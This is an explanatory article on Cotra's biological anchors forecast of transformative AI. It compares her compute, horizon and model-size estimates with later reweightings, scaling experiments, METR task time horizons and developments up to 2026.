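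Some of her other reasons for earlier dates applied to every anchor. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. Profitable AI products could attract more investment in research, and early AI systems could do some of that research themselves. On the other side, she was surprised that companies had not found more valuable uses for language models, such as personal or coding assistants that people were excited about. She judged the reasons for earlier dates much stronger overall.

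Readers of the update objected to the lower bar. One argued that AI research is limited by computation as well as by human labour, so automating the labour might not make progress many times faster. The gains on the two benchmarks that had improved fastest had come mainly from applying enormous amounts of computation to fairly simple methods. Another reader accepted that a model could find useful small changes to training methods, but doubted that these would lead to fundamentally better learning. If either objection is right, a coding model with a short horizon could be very useful without being transformative.

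### Hobbhahn's reweighting

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, published his own version of the model in late 2022. He gave a best guess, a more aggressive estimate, and an "independent impression" that allowed for wars, pandemics and other things the model omits.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Best guess | Independent impression | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 30% | 40% |
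| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 31% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| Model's computation relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.6 times | 0.1 times |
| Algorithms halve compute every | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2041 | 2032 |

Hobbhahn's best guess is 16 years earlier than Cotra's 2020 median, although he gave the short horizon only four percentage points more weight and assumed slightly slower hardware progress. Most of the difference comes from his other inputs. He thought a transformative model would need about 30 times less computation per subjective second than Cotra did. Since P falls along with F, her formula then gives a training requirement about 500 times lower, which brings the date forward by about seven years at her growth rates. His assumption of faster algorithmic progress brings it forward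 further.

His dates, like Cotra's, are for when developers can afford the computation, and he allowed up to four more years for them to build the system and for it to affect the economy. In December 2023 he wrote that he now expected TAI sooner than his aggressive estimate, with a median of 2030 or earlier.

### An experiment on horizon length

All these estimates kept Cotra's assumption that training compute grows in proportion to the horizon. Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman provided some evidence on this in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained models of different sizes on several video games, including a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and on a toy task using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

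Scores in games don't always rise smoothly with more training, so the researchers converted each score into the least compute any of their models needed to reach it. Measured this way, performance followed a power law in both model size and experience. The best model size for a given compute budget also followed a power law, as it does for language models.

On the digit task, they varied the horizon length and found that this mostly changed the coefficient of the relationship between compute and the best model size, while the exponent stayed about the same. This broadly supports the form of Cotra's formula, in which H multiplies training compute but does not change α.

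The experiment is weaker support for strict proportionality. If training needs a fixed amount of compute plus an amount that grows with the horizon, the exponent can still stay the same, but moving from a one-second to a 32-second horizon would raise the total less than 32-fold. The GPT-N anchor would then save less compute than Cotra estimated. Labelling digits is also much simpler than research or management, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on short tasks would learn to carry out projects lasting months.

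## How the hypothesis compares with AI systems up to December 2026

Cotra forecast the growth of computing power well. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to use about 4e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5e26. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, notes that the 1e26 figure covers every stage of training.

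### Training compute in 2020 terms

Cotra estimated the training compute required with 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison with a 2026 training run should account for six years of algorithmic progress. For the short horizon, she assumed that the requirement would halve every three years. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 suggest that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year.

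| Algorithmic progress | Gain over six years | Effective compute of a 1e26 FLOP run | Shortfall from 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every three years | 4-fold | 4e26 | 25,000-fold |
| Threefold a year | 730-fold | 7e28 | 140-fold |
| Sixfold a year | 47,000-fold | 5e30 | 2-fold |

At either of the faster rates, algorithms would have passed Cotra's hundredfold limit on the total gain before 2025.

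Adjusted at the sixfold rate, a 1e26 FLOP run is within a factor of two of the published short-horizon median and about five times the 1e30 FLOP required for a one-second horizon. But no AI system has made the world economy grow ten times faster. If the sixfold rate applies to TAI, then either training TAI with a one-second horizon takes more computation than the central estimate, or developers take some years to turn sufficient computation into a working system.

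There are good reasons not to apply it so directly. Researchers try to raise scores on the benchmarks they measure, which is why Cotra expected slower progress towards TAI. The gain also depends on scale. Tom Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so no single multiplier converts 2026 compute into 2020 compute. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 1e25. Benchmark scores also rise when a model reasons for longer before answering, which uses compute after training.

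Measures of progress at the same company can also diverge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss (a model's error in predicting text) fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), progress on measures of what the models could do did not speed up as much.

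Kaplan's figures are still a reason to favour the faster rates. If frontier models used less computation than outsiders believed, better algorithms must account for more of their improvement. The remaining gap is probably between 2-fold and 140-fold on present tasks, but nobody has measured it for TAI.

### How much the choice of horizon matters

John Crox used Epoch AI's data to check the inputs of Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander reports Crox's finding that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold he says Cotra and Davidson had assumed. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year instead of 30%. With the corrected inputs, the date for human-level AI in Davidson's model moves from 2043 to 2030.

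The 3.6 may be a mistake, because Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth in physical compute. Cotra's short-horizon inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4-fold a year, which would make the error larger than he reports.

If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from the value in the middle row of the table, developers would reach 1e31 effective FLOP around the start of 2029 and 3e31, the figure behind the central date of 2037, by mid-2029. This assumes that physical compute keeps growing quickly. Kaplan's figures show that a developer can advance the frontier without the largest runs.

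Alexander argues that the horizon mattered much less than the error in estimating algorithmic progress. He finds a brain-scale model with a horizon of hours to days the most plausible anchor. This anchor lies near the middle of Cotra's range, so using it alone would barely have changed her overall forecast. He also points out that a difference of a few orders of magnitude between horizons matters little when the whole distance is about twelve orders of magnitude.

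He is right about the overall median, but the horizon still affects the date under any one hypothesis. The medium-horizon requirement is about 3,000 times the short-horizon one. Developers would need more than nine years to cover that difference if growth is 2.4-fold a year, and almost three and a half years if it is 10.7-fold.

### Model size

Current models are still far smaller than the model in Cotra's estimate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts GPT-4 at about 1e12 parameters, 300 times fewer than her central value of 3e14. AI companies seldom publish the sizes of newer models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 4.5e11 parameters on each token. He assumed that this is one-eighth of their parameters, which implies a total of about 3.6e12, about 80 times fewer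 than Cotra's figure.

Nesov's guess is consistent with Kaplan's limit. Nesov assumed 60 training tokens per active parameter, or 2.7e13 tokens in total, so training would take about 7e25 FLOP at the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The gap in processing is even larger. A model with 4.5e11 active parameters performs roughly 9e11 FLOP per token, or about 3e12 FLOP per subjective second at a human reading speed. Cotra's central estimate for F is 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, more than 3,000 times higher.

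Nobody has tested a brain-scale network of the kind the hypothesis describes, and some weaknesses of current models may come from their size rather than from how they get feedback. If a model near today's size became transformative, Cotra's estimates of F and P would have been much too high, even if she was right that short feedback loops could be enough.

### Feedback in current training

Developers train a leading language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text and gets feedback on every prediction. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, and a checker rewards the attempts that succeed. The model may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets any reward.

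In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much a model can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (RL). A token of text provides at most about 16 bits of information early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model already predicts most of it. A task graded only as success or failure provides at most one bit per attempt. Reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 used 10,000 tokens or more on a hard problem, and Ord guessed about a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour or two. RL on these longer tasks may therefore provide around a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

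These are upper limits, and Ord noted several reasons to be cautious. For example, developers can reward partial success, and knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hastily written internet comment.

RL nevertheless takes a growing share of training compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) roughly estimates that RL used about 1% as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and perhaps 10% as much for o3. A chart from xAI showed RL and pretraining using about equal amounts of compute for Grok 4. AI companies rarely publish such figures.

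He also estimated that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition benchmark from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more computation when answering, or about 10,000 times more RL. Combining this with other estimates, he calculated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL. Developers had been able to make such increases cheaply only because they started with so little RL.

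Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* disputes how far this result extends. The data on RL scaling are limited, and developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. Low information per token also does not explain the slow improvement by itself. A constant 10,000-fold disadvantage would multiply the compute needed for every score by the same factor, without making further gains harder to achieve.

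### The horizon this training implies

Cotra's measure is an average over data points, so it can be roughly calculated from these figures. At three or four tokens per subjective second, one token takes about 0.3 subjective seconds. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 48 subjective minutes, and one of a million tokens takes a little over three subjective days. On its own, RL on such tasks is medium-horizon training.

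It produces very few data points, however. If RL takes a share *s* of training compute, and a token costs the same in both stages, then pretraining supplies nearly all the data points and

average horizon ≈ 0.3 seconds / (1 − *s*)

If half the training compute goes to RL, as in Grok 4, the average horizon only doubles, to about 0.6 seconds. RL would have to use about 99% of training compute to raise the average to 32 seconds, the short-horizon median. By this calculation, training in 2025 had a shorter horizon than most of Cotra's range and was close to the "GPT-N" anchor that she separated out in 2022.

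The average doesn't show how much the slow feedback contributes. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss, but Radar Digital reports scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and more RL.

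Most of the computation has gone into training with short feedback, as the hypothesis predicts, but a good deal of the recent progress has come from training with longer feedback. If most of the remaining progress towards TAI has to come from RL on ever longer tasks, the average feedback length will rise and the short-horizon estimate will be too low.

### Task time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length, called the task time horizon, was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

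Alexander concludes from METR's results that the seconds anchor is "ruled out". He reasons that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet human-level AI has not arrived. This would follow if the anchor meant that TAI needs to plan only a few seconds ahead, which is roughly how he describes it. But Cotra's effective horizon concerns how soon feedback arrives in training, and a model that gets feedback on every token can still learn to do tasks that take people a day.

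Success on long tasks can therefore count in favour of the anchor. A model that completed 27-hour tasks after training only on next-token prediction would show that long-range skill can develop from short feedback. Current models are a less clear case because developers have also trained them on long tasks. Ord writes that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models but let them make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. Cotra's example of the simulated creature relies on the same principle. The reasoning models provide only modest support, though, because mathematics problems are much shorter than most research projects.

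No developer has trained a model that could clearly test the anchor. The test would need a brain-scale model trained mainly on short-horizon feedback with at least 1e31 effective FLOP. If such a model fell well short of transformative AI, the anchor's central estimate would be wrong.

METR's results bear on how long a transformative model's tasks need to be. Alexander doubts that TAI must handle projects lasting years, since organisations split most of them among people who come and go. Cotra, who now works at METR, makes a similar point in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one bug, but they can divide a month-long software project, and they nearly always divide one that takes years. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, groups of them might make steady progress on projects of any size. She expects this to work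 only partly, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

### Where feedback is slow

AI systems have had their largest successes on tasks where they can check their own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that by March 2026 public models had a task time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The AI repeatedly writes tests, runs them and fixes what fails, so a bad decision seldom ruins the result. In two trials, AI systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding ideas and choosing among them.

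METR found a similar contrast. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

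This is evidence for a longer horizon, since models are weakest where developers can't easily give them quick and accurate feedback. The weakness could also be due to slow progress in pretraining. Redwood Research suggests that judgement outside heavily trained areas comes mostly from pretraining, which has been improving two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, larger or better pretrained models might acquire this judgement without slow feedback.

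Ord also questions whether skills learned through RL transfer to other tasks. Pretraining covers almost every subject people write about, whereas RL improves the skills that developers choose. When DeepMind trained its early game-playing agents on one Atari game, they usually became worse at learning another. If RL on language models is similarly narrow, models that learn to do long programming tasks will not automatically become as good at long tasks in management or science.

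### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed the objection that Cotra had taken most seriously in 2020, that TAI must learn new skills efficiently. He argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they pick up context, study their own mistakes and improve with practice. A language model may follow a correction during a conversation, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. He thought that if progress stopped at that point, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

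Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that people also learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like RL. He thought AI systems learn in a similar way but less well, because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Developers can compensate by giving models far more practice, and what one model learns is available to every copy. He expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning from few examples. According to another reply, AI that could take over programming would speed up research and so bring on-the-job learning sooner. Both replies match the path Cotra described in 2022, in which inefficiently trained coding models come first.

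Results from 2026 partly support both sides. Models took on much longer software tasks without learning the way people do, but in the Redwood trials they were still not very good at using advice. A few minutes of human guidance each day would probably have helped a lot, because the systems often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a task time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error, and Cotra called her January prediction much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours on similar tasks by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The 27 hours METR reported in November is closer to her January prediction, but it comes from a harder set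 of tasks.

Cotra gave about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She thought the main things AI still lacked were research judgement and creativity. In a separate exchange with Greenblatt, she gave dates for a milestone weaker than TAI that amount to a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about a 5% chance that developers could even afford to train TAI by 2028.
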